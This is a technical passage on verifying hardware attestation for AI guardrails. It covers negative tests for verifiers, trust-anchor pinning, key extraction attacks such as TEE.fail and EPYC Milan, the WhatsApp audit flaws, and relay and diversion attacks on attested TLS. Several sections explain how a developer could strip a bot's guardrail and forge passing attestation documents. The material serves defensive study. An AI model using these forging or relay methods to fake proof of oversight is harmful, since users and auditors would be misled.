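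Comparing measurements isn't enough on Intel's SGX, an older technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. SGX records debug mode in a separate flag, so turning it on doesn't change the measurement. BlockSec's *~$4.1M Lost* (2026) describes how an attacker exploited this in June 2026 to take about $1.7 million from Taiko, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain.

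Taiko had accidentally published the private key it used to sign its enclave programs. The attacker used that key to run Taiko's own approved program in debug mode. The program's measurement and its publisher's identity matched the expected values, and Taiko's verifier didn't check the debug flag. Debug mode removes the protection from the enclave's memory, so the attacker could copy the key that the program used to sign its results. The attacker then signed false results with the copied key, and Taiko's contracts released the money.

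A service that signs receipts with an attested key has the same weakness if its verifier accepts debug mode, because the operator could copy the key and sign any answer.

The medium-severity finding in Cantina's review is a false rejection. A signed Nitro image typically reports registers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, which aren't consecutive. Coinbase's code counted six registers and rejected any register number above five, so it refused genuine documents from signed images. None of the existing tests included register 8. Coinbase has since fixed the error.

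Cantina also noticed that the code assumed the unprotected header was empty. If the header contained an entry, the code would read that entry as the payload. Cantina recommends skipping the whole header, which would help if AWS ever changed the format. But a verifier that skips the header will also accept a document to which somebody has added an unsigned entry. This is another reason not to identify documents by their full hash.

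### A fuller set of tests

A good negative test breaks one thing and leaves everything else valid. If a tester uses last week's document to check how the verifier handles expired certificates, the verifier may reject the document for its old nonce without checking the date. The tests below avoid this.

| Test | How to create it | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong root | Create a root and a signing certificate, then sign a document with the right registers, nonce and commitment | Invalid certificate |
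| Expired certificate | Set the test clock four hours ahead, and allow documents up to a day old | Expired certificate |
| Old document | Set the test clock ten minutes ahead, with a five-minute limit | Stale document |
| Stale nonce | Request an answer, issue a new nonce, then present the first document | Nonce mismatch |
| Debug mode | Start the approved image with the debug option | Unexpected program |
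| Edited kernel | Rebuild the image with the same application and a different kernel setting | Unexpected program |
| Swapped request | Pair a genuine answer and its document with a different question | Request mismatch |
| Cut stream | Remove the last chunk together with its signature | Incomplete answer |
| Cut stream with the signature moved | Remove the last chunk and attach its signature to the previous one | Tampered |
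| Missing proof | Delete the document from the reply | Answer withheld |
| Second signature | Replace *s* with *n* − *s* | Accepted, with the same identifier as the original |
| Nothing altered | Use genuine documents, including one from a signed image | Accepted |

The Telegram demonstration would fail at least the stale-nonce and swapped-request tests, because its document contains no nonce and its commitment leaves out the request.

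The expired-certificate test would expose the option in Gonzalez's sample code that turns off date checking, which none of the three Proof-of-Guardrail changes would. The test should cover every level of the certificate chain. Cantina found that when Coinbase's code used stored certificates, it checked the expiry of only a certificate and its immediate parent. The flaw wasn't exploitable, because the code's only callers submitted the full chain every time, and Coinbase has fixed it.

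Each test should require the expected error, since a rejection for some other reason doesn't show whether the check works. One way to validate a test is to remove the check temporarily and confirm that the test then fails.

Developers can use existing tests for signature arithmetic. BoringSSL, Google's cryptographic library, includes ECDSA test cases with extreme intermediate values and unusual encodings, along with references to related flaws in real software. These cases use the P-256 curve, so a Nitro verifier would need equivalent ones for P-384.

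### Results from the AEX prototype

Guan tested AEX with a broader set of failures than Jin and colleagues used. The prototype ran on one computer, with a gateway that acted as the verifier, two proxies that could rewrite messages, and a simulated model provider. It passed all 60 tests, of which 29 covered individual functions, 25 the whole path from client to provider, and six the browser interface. The whole-path tests included changed requests, tampered outputs and cut streams, and checked that the verifier reported the right state for each.

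The same library did the canonicalization, signing and verification. If it wrote an unusual number incorrectly in canonical JSON, it would repeat the error during verification and the check would still pass. Only an independent implementation would reveal such an error, and Guan acknowledges that AEX doesn't yet have one, or a public set of test cases for different programming languages.

Guan also measured speed in 100 runs, 20 for each of five scenarios.

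| Scenario | Median verification time |
|---|---|
| Single response | 0.495 ms |
| Single response that a proxy rewrote | 0.710 ms |
| Stream with a checkpoint | 0.843 ms |
| Single response to a rewritten request | 0.952 ms |
| Stream that a proxy rewrote | 1.491 ms |

The rewritten request takes longer than the plain one partly because the verifier has to fetch keys from three issuers. On a real network those downloads would probably take far longer than the cryptography, unless the client already had the keys.

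All 100 runs used genuine responses, and the verifier accepted every one, so they are evidence about false rejections but not about missed tampering. The 3% limit for 100 trials doesn't apply because it assumes independent trials. The simulator always behaves the same way, so 20 runs of one scenario provide little more evidence than one run.

### Costs in time and money

The delay from using an enclave comes mostly from running the agent and the guardrail inside it. Jin and colleagues measured these average times for a content-safety guardrail, Llama Guard 3, and a fact-checking guardrail, Loki:

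| Step | Without enclave | With enclave | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Reply to the same prompts | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Reply to the same prompts | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

Creating an attestation document takes 97.8 milliseconds and verifying it takes 5.1 milliseconds. Including both steps, the total time for a fact-checked answer rises from about 17.9 seconds to 22.9 seconds. Jin and colleagues attribute most of the increase to encryption and to the network proxies that the enclave has to communicate through.

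The percentages are rough because individual times varied widely, with a spread of 1,663 milliseconds around the average of 2,828, and because the experiments called outside model services whose speed the researchers didn't control. Jin and colleagues report an average overhead of 34%, which matches the average of the two Llama Guard rows. The average of all four rows is 30%.

They also compare server prices. The m5.xlarge that ran the enclave costs $0.192 an hour, and a t3.micro, which they consider sufficient for the agent without an enclave, costs $0.0104. The enclave server is therefore 18.5 times as expensive, at roughly $140 a month compared with $8.

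The m5.xlarge has 16 gigabytes of memory and four virtual processors, while the t3.micro has one gigabyte and two virtual processors that can run at full speed only in bursts. Most of the price difference is for the larger machine, and AWS doesn't charge extra for the enclave. Jin and colleagues say they needed the larger machine because a Nitro enclave keeps its whole system in memory, including the Linux kernel and supporting software.

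The factor of 18.5 is therefore a fair estimate for a developer who would otherwise rent the smallest adequate server. A developer who already rents an m5.xlarge with enough spare capacity would pay nothing more per hour. The first developer's extra 18 cents an hour comes to 0.18 cents per answer for a bot that gives 100 answers an hour, or 18 cents per answer for a bot that gives one.

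## Choosing and pinning the keys the verifier trusts

A verifier that passes every test in the previous section can still accept a forgery if it trusts the wrong key. Someone must choose the trust anchor before the first check and later decide when to replace it.

### Where the first key comes from

| Source | Example | Who could substitute a false key |
|---|---|---|
| Platform root with a published fingerprint | AWS's Nitro root | Someone who controls both the download and the page with the fingerprint |
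| Issuer's key list at a web address | AEX | Someone who controls the issuer's website |
| Public registry | Proof of Cloud Alliance | A majority of the members who approve entries |
| Key built into an app | A messaging app | The app's publisher |

AWS publishes the Nitro root certificate for download and lists its fingerprint, a 32-byte hash of the certificate, in the documentation. The user hashes the downloaded certificate and compares the result with the published fingerprint. Intel does the same for the root behind its SGX and TDX enclaves. Both the file and the fingerprint arrive over an ordinary web connection, so this step still relies on the company controlling its websites. But a fingerprint is short enough to compare with a copy from elsewhere, such as the source code of an independent verifier.

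In AEX, each issuer publishes its current public keys in a file at a fixed place on its website. This makes the keys easy for the issuer to replace, but it also makes them easy to replace for an attacker who breaks into the website.

A registry spreads the decision about which keys to trust over several parties. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that keeps a signed, append-only list of processors and their locations. Members vote on each addition. The registry lists processors instead of keys, but every processor signs with its own key, so the list also narrows which keys to accept.

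An app can carry its trust anchors in its code. This is safer than fetching them from a web page, because a website can easily show one visitor a different page, while researchers can examine the same app that everyone else installs. But users must still trust the app's publisher, which may also run the servers that the app checks, as Meta does with WhatsApp.

### When the suspect supplies the key

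Suppose the finance bot's website provides everything a user needs for verification: a root certificate, the expected measurement and a page that checks documents. A developer who has removed the guardrail can easily cheat in three ways.

| What the developer supplies | How the developer can cheat | Independent replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Root certificate | Create a root and sign false documents under it | AWS's root, with the fingerprint checked |
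| Expected measurement | Publish the measurement of the program without the guardrail | A value that the user or a trusted reviewer built from source |
| Checking page | Show "verified" for any document | Software from somebody else, on the user's own computer |

The developer can safely deliver the attestation document and the intermediate certificates, because the user can check them against a root certificate obtained from another source. If the root also came from the developer, a dishonest developer could forge the document and supply a root that validates it.

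Some of the services described earlier come close to this. The team that built the Telegram demonstration bot lists the expected register value on its own project page, and OpenGradient's checking page covers OpenGradient's own enclaves. Such pages are useful for learning the procedure and for catching changes made by a router, but they offer little protection against the service that runs them.

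### Why finding a key is not enough

An AEX attestation includes its issuer's name, which the client uses to find the issuer's key list. If a router rewrites an answer, signs the new version with its own key and names itself as the issuer, the client will download the key from the router's list and find the signature valid, but it will have confirmed only that the key belongs to the router.

Guan therefore requires the client to decide separately which issuers it trusts. The client can keep a list of approved issuers, pin a key, or require the issuer to match the address of the service it called. The last rule fails if the client calls the router directly, because the router is then both the service and the issuer. To detect the router's edits, the client needs a list that names the model provider. The same applies to every gateway that signs a record of a permitted edit.

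Hardware roots have a similar limit. A chain that ends at Intel's root shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine Intel processor, but anyone can buy one.

### Replacing and withdrawing keys

Issuers change their keys periodically to limit how long a stolen key stays useful. Suppose an issuer does so on 1 June, and its clients accept attestations for up to 90 days. The old public key has to stay in the list until 30 August, or clients will reject genuine answers from late May. Guan recommends this kind of overlap.

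If somebody steals the old key, the issuer has to remove it from the list at once, and the genuine answers from May will fail verification too. Clients with a stored copy of the list will keep accepting the stolen key until they refresh it. Frequent refreshing shortens that period, but it also lets an attacker force needless downloads by sending attestations with invented key identifiers, because a poorly designed client will download the whole list again for each one. Guan suggests limiting these downloads for each issuer.

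Pinning the key itself protects a client even if an attacker takes over the issuer's website, but the client then breaks whenever the issuer makes a planned key change. AWS avoids this by signing each document with a certificate that lasts three hours and chains to a root certificate that lasts 30 years. A verifier can store that one root and doesn't need to replace it when the signing certificate changes.

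The scheme is weakest when a key higher up the chain is stolen, because AWS instructs verifiers to disable revocation lists and the three-hour limit applies only to the last certificate. A thief with an intermediate key could issue new signing certificates, and verifiers would accept them until the intermediate expired. If the root key leaked, every verifier would need a new root. A quantum computer might also break the P-384 signatures within the root's thirty-year lifetime. A developer should therefore store the root where a software update can replace it quickly but the service being checked cannot.

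To check an Intel TDX document, a verifier needs current revocation lists, patch-level data and the expected identity of the enclave that signs for the platform. Intel tells operators to set up a caching service for this data, either on each machine or centrally. Intel signs the data, so the verifier can detect any alteration, but a compromised cache could still return an old copy from before Intel revoked a key. The verifier therefore has to check the dates and treat missing data as a failure.

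A verifier needs a trustworthy clock to check dates, but it may not have one when it runs on somebody else's machine. In WhatsApp's system, where enclaves connect to one another, a malicious host might turn back an enclave's clock to make an expired approval look current. According to the October 2026 update of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the enclave prevents this by getting an authenticated time from the network when it starts, then counting forward with a processor timer that the host cannot influence.

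### Checking an old document offline

An auditor who examines the finance bot's advice a year later needs independent evidence that the document existed before its certificate expired. The user can prepare this in advance:

1. Save the document, the question, the answer, the nonce and the source code or manifest behind the expected measurement.
2. Submit a hash of the document's signed content to a transparency log or a timestamping service, and save the signed reply.
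3. Save the root certificate and the log's public key, with a note of where each came from.

The auditor later verifies the log's signature, then checks the certificates as of the logged date instead of today's. The remaining checks are the same as for a new document, and none of them needs a network connection. The signing certificate lasts only three hours, so the user has to log the document promptly. If the user logged it the next morning, the auditor couldn't rule out that somebody signed it after the certificate expired.

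For an Intel or AMD document, the user should also save the certificates, revocation lists and patch-level data from that day. The auditor should still check for later news, such as a key theft. If a thief stole the signing key in June, only log entries made before the theft remain good evidence.

### Firmware versions and permitted processors

In two high-severity findings from the WhatsApp audit, the AMD key was genuine but the app had too little reason to trust it. One concerns the firmware version on AMD's security processor, the part of the chip that signs attestation reports.

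AMD ties its signing keys to firmware versions. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how. Each chip contains a secret root seed *S*, which the chip hashes repeatedly. In a simplified version with one firmware component, whose version number *v* runs from 0 to 255, the secret behind the signing key is

*K*ᵥ = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(*S*),

where the exponent is the number of times the chip applies the hash function H. Firmware version 24 can compute the secret for version 20 by hashing its own secret four more times. Version 20 cannot compute the secret for version 24, because that would mean reversing the hash. AMD issues a separate certificate for each chip and version, so the certificate reveals which version a key belongs to.

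Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's app didn't use this safeguard. The app read the firmware version from the attestation report, which the firmware itself writes, and didn't compare it with the version in AMD's certificate. An attacker who had broken version 20 could write "version 24" in the report, sign it with the version 20 key and attach the genuine certificate for that key. The report would then have a valid signature and appear to come from current firmware.

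The app now reads the version from the signed certificate and rejects anything below a minimum set in its own source code. The server cannot lower that minimum, but Meta has to update the app to raise it, and phones without the update will keep accepting the older firmware.

The other finding was that Meta needed further controls on which processors the app could trust. Trail of Bits points out that AMD's design doesn't fully protect against advanced physical attacks, and a chip that an attacker bought and keeps at home has the same kind of certificate chain as one in Meta's data centre. Meta has since published the identities of its authorised hosts in external logs. A verifier can tell chips apart because AMD's report has a field for an identifier unique to the chip, as Asad and colleagues show.

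### Keys taken from up-to-date machines

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack disclosed in October 2025. The attack obtained attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. It requires physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. Earlier work put the cost of a comparable setup at about $170,000.

The researchers tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 EPYC processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6 as affected. On Intel, the researchers got the platform's attestation key and could sign a document for any program. On AMD, they extracted a signing key belonging to a program inside the enclave.

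The AMD result matters for receipts, which a program signs with exactly this kind of key.

Chuang and colleagues also tested real software, defeating Intel's protection for applications built on dstack, a toolkit from Phala for running programs in enclaves. They ran one of these applications, a front end for a language model, without any enclave protection, and it still passed attestation.

### The EPYC Milan result

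In work that became public in May 2026, Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP, using only software and no physical access. The attacker needs full control of the host machine and its firmware, which the machine's owner has.

The root seed is *S* in the formula above. An attacker who steals it can compute *K*ᵥ for every version, sign a report with the key for the newest firmware, and attach AMD's genuine certificate for that version. Comparing the report with the certificate therefore no longer helps.

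Each chip has a different seed, so the thief can forge reports only for chips they have controlled. If the verifier accepts any genuine chip, the thief needs to have controlled only one.

### What a forged document looks like

Suppose the finance bot ran on an Intel machine and its developer had the platform's key. The developer could write a document for the advice "Put all $20,000 into the token", and the user's verifier would report the following.

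| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Signature | Valid |
| Certificate chain | Ends at Intel's root |
| Revocation list | No entry, unless somebody has discovered the theft and Intel has acted |
| Patch level | Up to date |
| Measurement | The expected value, which the developer copied into the document |
| Nonce | Matches, because the developer can sign a new document at any time |
| Commitment | Matches the question and the false answer |

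Every check passes. The user might notice only that the document comes from an unfamiliar processor, and only if they have a list of familiar ones.

The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. That is mildly reassuring, but a victim would have seen very few signs of an attack.

### Weighing the makers' replies

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no fix for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Intel also left its position on physical attacks unchanged. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated it cannot fix the underlying weakness in current processors with an update.

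The makers' position is consistent with their earlier documents, and it is reasonable for a company that rents servers in a well-guarded data centre. Whether it is good enough for a user depends on who might attack:

- **The finance bot on AWS.** The developer rents the server and cannot touch it. AWS can, but the user already has to trust AWS to measure the program honestly. Neither paper tested Nitro Enclaves.
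- **WhatsApp.** Meta owns the machines, and the system is supposed to keep messages private from Meta. Physical access is therefore part of the problem the system has to solve.
- **Computers owned by strangers.** Some networks let anyone join with a valid attestation, wherever the machine is. The owner has both a motive and unlimited time alone with the hardware.

In the last case, an Intel or AMD attestation with no further evidence about the machine gives little assurance against tampering by the machine's owner. It still protects against outsiders and against owners who lack the skill to attack it, but TEE.fail considerably lowered the skill required.

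Meta's white paper quotes a definition in which an enclave keeps out anyone "with physical access to the hardware". This is more than AMD promises, although Meta adds that the exact guarantees vary with the maker's threat model. Meta also acknowledges that some links between NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs are unencrypted, and partly defends this by saying that equipment for intercepting them isn't commercially available. TEE.fail shows how quickly an argument from the cost of equipment can become outdated, though it doesn't show that anyone can intercept those links.

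AMD cannot give the same answer to the Milan result, because SEV-SNP is meant to withstand a malicious host. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first stage as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that doesn't work on newer firmware. Shen and Qin also reproduce AMD's reply about the second stage, which says an internal expert saw no need for action because that stage depends on the first.

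That reply helps an owner who wants to protect their own machine, since they can install newer firmware. It doesn't help a remote user who suspects the owner, because the owner can go back to the old firmware, take the seed, and sign reports that list the latest version. Shen and Qin's criticism seems right on this point, and a cautious verifier should refuse all Milan processors when the owner is a suspect. AMD has a separate root certificate for each processor generation, so the verifier can do this by leaving out the Milan root.

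AMD sometimes fixes problems that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes updates that AMD issued in late 2025 as an extra precaution against a different firmware flaw. On Milan, the update left the boot loader's version number unchanged, so a verifier that checks only that number cannot determine whether a machine has the update. AMD lists a separate flag in the attestation report that shows this.

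### Lists of permitted processors

Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors known to be in secure places. Sakurai's TEE Anchor is a simple way to do this. An organisation reads the identifier of each of its chips from evidence signed by the maker, then issues its own certificate for that identifier. The verifier checks the attestation document as usual, then checks that the organisation has certified the same chip. TEE Anchor certifies the chip's identifier rather than its attestation key because the key changes with every firmware update.

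An attacker who has taken a key from a chip at home might try to pass it off as a key from one of a bank's machines. The attacker can copy the bank's published certificates, but those identify other chips. The maker's certificate for the attacker's key identifies the home chip, so the identifiers don't match.

On AMD, the identifier is also a field in the report, and someone who steals the signing key can write anything there. The verifier has to confirm that AMD's certificate for the key belongs to the same chip. A verifier that skips this check repeats WhatsApp's mistake with the firmware version.

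The organisation can revoke a chip itself, without waiting for the maker. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel hardware. Sakurai had no Arm hardware and used an emulator for the Arm tests.

Other methods make a similar link between a machine and whoever is responsible for it:

- **AMD's cloud-provider keys.** AMD can issue a signing key to a registered cloud company, so that a report shows which company's machine produced it. Sakurai notes that this works only on AMD and appears to be open only to cloud companies.
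- **Intel's ownership endorsements.** Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, specify a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. The format has no built-in way to revoke a statement, and Intel's software makes it valid for five years by default. If the owner sold the machine after one year, the endorsement could vouch for the buyer's machine for another four. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods.

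### Trusted sites

A verifier can't tell from a list of chips where they are now. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), by Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, proposes a method called Data Center Execution Assurance. It links the enclave's evidence to a TPM, a separate security component on the host that the cloud company certifies as its own. Sakurai objects that TPMs have also had serious flaws and reports that one TPM statement takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. That delay would matter if the check ran for every answer, but hardly at all if it ran only when the program starts.

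The Proof of Cloud Alliance goes further and may require members to see a machine in person or attach a tamper-evident radio tag to it. This is expensive, but it involves people who don't work for the machine's owner.

The value of any such list depends on who signs it. A bank's list of its own machines protects customers from an outsider with a stolen key, but not from the bank itself, which could attack a machine already on the list. Meta's published host identities have the same limit, because an engineer could tamper with a listed chip without leaving the public trace that adding a chip would. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines and leaves the organisation to handle that risk.

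Guarding the building also doesn't protect against the Milan result, because an administrator could extract the seed remotely from a machine in a locked data centre. The machine's identifier, owner and location would not change.

### Several independent roots

A verifier could also require evidence under two makers' roots so that a thief would need two keys, but one forged document can be enough if the verifier relies on it to connect the other maker's evidence to the machine. Using a forged Intel document, Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as if it described their own, and ran the work on an unprotected GPU.

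Two roots add protection only if each one covers the answer separately. The finance bot's developer could send the question and the finished answer to a second enclave on another maker's hardware at another company's site. This enclave would run its own copy of the guardrail and sign its own commitment to Hash(*x*, *r*). The user would accept the advice only if both attestation documents passed, so a developer with one stolen platform key could not forge the result.

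The second enclave wouldn't have to run the language model again, but it would receive only the finished answer, not the tool calls behind it. It would also roughly double the cost of the guardrail, and a failure at either site would block the answer. That is probably excessive for a casual chatbot on AWS, but it makes more sense for an agent that can move large sums of money and runs on hardware its operator owns.

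## Tying the statement to this connection and this machine

An attestation document can pass every check on its keys and registers but still be out of date or describe a computer other than the one the user is talking to.

### Replay in WhatsApp's system

WhatsApp's Private Processing was vulnerable to replay attacks before its launch. Trail of Bits found that its attestation reports contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the phone. An attacker who broke into an enclave once could therefore copy its report and TLS keys, set up a fake server anywhere and present the report to every phone that connected.

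TLS normally limits the damage from a theft like this because each session uses new encryption keys, so stealing one session's keys exposes only that conversation. Without a freshness check, a single theft also compromised later conversations. Trail of Bits points out that breaking into an enclave once is usually much easier than doing so for every session.

Meta's fix uses the client random, a random value that every TLS client sends in its first message. The enclave now includes this value in its report, and the phone rejects a report containing any other value.

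A matching nonce shows that a genuine enclave produced the document after the client asked for it, but not that the client's connection ends in that enclave.

### Joining attestation to the connection

The Telegram bot can't offer a direct connection to its enclave, because Telegram's servers pass on every message. A web app from the same developer could, but the developer's host server would still carry the traffic, so the user would need to know that the encryption ends inside the enclave and not on the host. *Separate but Together* (Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a basic requirement for a secure channel to an enclave.

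An ordinary TLS certificate identifies the website, and an attestation document identifies a program in some enclave. As *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out, both can be valid and still belong to different endpoints. Attested TLS is a family of protocols that try to tie the certificate and the attestation document to the same endpoint.

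A connection in the current version, TLS 1.3, starts with a handshake:

1. The client sends a random nonce and a key share, *g*ᵃ, keeping the number *a* secret.
2. The server replies with its own key share, *g*ᵇ. Both sides can now compute the shared secret *g*ᵃᵇ, which an eavesdropper cannot.
3. The server sends its certificate, signs the messages so far with the certificate's private key, and sends a "Finished" message.
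4. The client checks these and sends its own "Finished" message. Both sides then derive the keys that encrypt the actual question and answer.

In a typical attested version, the enclave generates the certificate's key pair and puts a hash of the public key into its attestation document. If the private key has never left the enclave, the signature in step 3 shows that the connection ends inside the enclave.

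Designs differ in when the enclave produces the document. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) list the attacks they know of for each design.

| When the enclave attests | Example | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | Intel's RA-TLS | Replay and diversion |
| During the handshake | Meta, Contrast, Cocos AI | Diversion and relay |
| After the handshake | An IETF draft | None listed |

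Meta also calls its protocol RA-TLS, but its enclave makes a new certificate for each request, after receiving the client's nonce.

### Diversion to another genuine enclave

In a diversion, the client reaches a server it didn't intend to use, and that server has valid evidence of its own. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) reports this weakness in Intel's RA-TLS and in a draft IETF standard for attestation during the handshake. Both protocols send the attestation evidence in place of the ordinary certificate, so the client learns which program is running but not whose server it is on. The measurement doesn't include the server's name either, so an attacker could divert the client to a different data centre, according to slides from the software conference FOSDEM (2026).

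Diversion is a serious problem for the finance bot because the measurement doesn't cover the private agent. Anyone can build the public program *f*, load a reckless agent into it and run it in a rented Nitro enclave. If an attacker diverted the user to that enclave, the AWS signature, the measurement, the nonce and the commitment would all pass, but the agent might still advise the user to buy the token.

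The client can prevent this by also requiring an ordinary certificate for the developer's domain name. It could instead tell the developer's deployment from a stranger's copy by checking PCR3, the register for the host server's AWS role, or PCR4, the register for the server itself.

### Seven bindings that don't stop relay

In a relay attack, the client receives fresh evidence from the right enclave while the client's encrypted connection ends on another machine. Checking the evidence against a list of permitted processors doesn't expose the relay, because the evidence comes from a permitted processor.

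Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet studied relay in a paper for the computer security conference ESORICS 2026. They used ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. To isolate relay, they started from a model in which they had already fixed diversion.

The property they tested says, in effect, that the client and the enclave must be on the same connection. For any evidence *e* and connection secrets *k* and *k*′,

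client accepts *e* on a connection with secret *k*, and enclave issues *e* on a connection with secret *k*′ ⇒ *k* = *k*′.

In a relay, *k* and *k*′ differ. TLS derives several secrets during a handshake, so the property has three levels.

| Level | Secret that must match | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared secret *g*ᵃᵇ | The two key shares |
| 2 | Client's handshake secret | *g*ᵃᵇ and the complete first message from each side |
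| 3 | Client's application secret | *g*ᵃᵇ and all messages up to the server's "Finished" |

Level 3 implies level 2, which implies level 1. Level 3 matters most to the user because the application secret produces the key that encrypts the question.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) then tried seven choices for the data that the evidence covers. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* lists where each one is in use. The last column gives the main reason each choice fails.

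| | Evidence covers | Used in | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client's TLS nonce | Meta's earlier design | Another machine can pass the nonce on |
| 2 | Separate attestation nonce | – | Same as 1 |
| 3 | Early exporter, a value computed from the client's first message | – | Contains no secret shared by the two ends |
| 4 | Server's public key | – | Fails if the private key leaks |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | – | Still contains no shared secret |
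| 6 | 2 and 4 | Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, Meta's updated design | Fails if the private key leaks |
| 7 | 2, 3 and 4 | An early version of the draft standard | Fails if the private key leaks |

ProVerif found all seven insecure. Level 3 is unreachable because the server sends its evidence before its "Finished" message, so the evidence can't cover the application secret, which doesn't exist yet. Sardar and his co-authors propose a different binding, in the server's signature over the handshake, that reaches level 2.

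Formal analysis covers only the properties and attackers included in its model. In a 2024 conference abstract, Sardar recommended attestation during the handshake, citing its formal verification and low delay. The later work added a leaked key to the model and checked whether both ends shared the same secrets. Sardar's talk abstract, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, notes that Trail of Bits had also reviewed Meta's system at length without finding the relay.

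### How serious is CVE-2026-33697?

The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists this flaw as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The entry covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a system for running joint computations on private data in enclaves. According to the entry, *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks*, the evidence covers the temporary TLS key but not the TLS channel, so an attacker who extracts that key can relay or divert the session.

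The attacker needs the key, which is supposed to stay in the enclave's memory. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, getting it takes physical access or an advanced attack on the processor, such as a side channel. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues describe other ways the key could leak or be guessed, including a bug in the program or poor random numbers. They point to some AMD Zen 5 processors that could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. Such a flaw might make a key predictable without a break-in, though it doesn't show that anyone has guessed a TLS key this way.

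Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina reply for Cocos AI in *TLS and TEEs*. They accept the analysis and say their protocol is secure as long as the private key stays in the enclave, but that it shouldn't depend on this alone. They also point out that Cocos AI makes a new key for every connection.

Under WhatsApp's original design, an attacker could reuse one stolen key and report indefinitely. With a fresh key and nonce for each connection, the attacker has to obtain each new key while the client waits for the handshake to finish. A brief break-in would probably not be enough, but a lasting weakness, such as predictable random numbers, could be.

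Ordinary TLS also fails if someone steals the server's private key. The criticism of attested TLS is that users might expect the attestation to protect them in that case, but with these bindings it doesn't.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues list 14 published vulnerability entries against attestation during the handshake, with severities of up to 9.0–10.0. There are fewer than 14 separate flaws, because three of the entries are different identifiers for the original Cocos AI problem. The most severe entry concerns Contrast policies that don't detect every substituted software image, which is a problem with measurement rather than with the connection. Another, rated 9.1, is an ordinary missing check that could let Cocos AI accept AMD evidence with an empty program-data field.

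They also compare the 7.5 with lower scores for attacks on enclave hardware and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in the field. The scores only weakly support that ranking, because TEE.fail, which lets an attacker forge whole documents, has no score.

### The move to attestation after the handshake

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues recommend that developers attest after the handshake instead. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, specify how. Slides from an IETF (2026) meeting outline the steps:

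1. The client and server complete a standard TLS handshake.
2. The client requests an authenticator over the encrypted connection.
3. The server returns a certificate, a signature and a "Finished" value, with its attestation evidence inside the certificate message.
4. The client verifies them. The key for the "Finished" value comes from the secrets of this particular connection.

A machine that relayed evidence from a different connection would have the wrong secrets for the last step. TLS needs no changes, and the client can repeat the request later on the same connection. After the WhatsApp audit, Trail of Bits recommended this draft to builders of similar systems.

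The extra exchange adds a delay, which Sardar named as a drawback of this approach in a 2024 abstract. One more round trip matters little for a bot that takes more than two seconds to write a reply. Miladinovic and colleagues are also concerned that application data would start to flow before attestation is complete. The client can avoid exposing anything by holding the user's question until it has checked the evidence.

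*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (September 2026) proposes an alternative called TL-SLatch. It attests that the server's key share for the current connection, *g*ᵇ in the notation above, originated in a protected environment. The ordinary certificate still identifies the service, but a thief who had only its private key would lack the secret behind the attested key share.

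Developers have responded in different ways:

- **The draft standard.** Its authors withdrew it on 23 July 2026. Several of them are working on a successor, which combines attestation during and after the handshake. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues object that its first part still doesn't prevent relay and that the second part makes the first unnecessary.
- **Privasys.** This maker of enclave software moved two of its TLS libraries to attestation after the handshake on 4 September.
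- **Contrast.** The September draft by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues lists this product from Edgeless Systems as still vulnerable. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), an entry dated 27 September, suggests by its title that version 1.16.0 fixes the problem.
- **Meta.** The same September draft lists Meta's system as vulnerable. The version of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025) from 20 October 2026 still describes attestation during the handshake. The report covers the client's nonce and the enclave's public key, which is the sixth binding in the table. The protection therefore still depends on the private key staying in the enclave.

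The replacement isn't a finished standard either. The July 2026 version of the exported-authenticator draft is still an individual proposal, and Sardar says its formal analysis is under way.

### A vendor's defence of attestation

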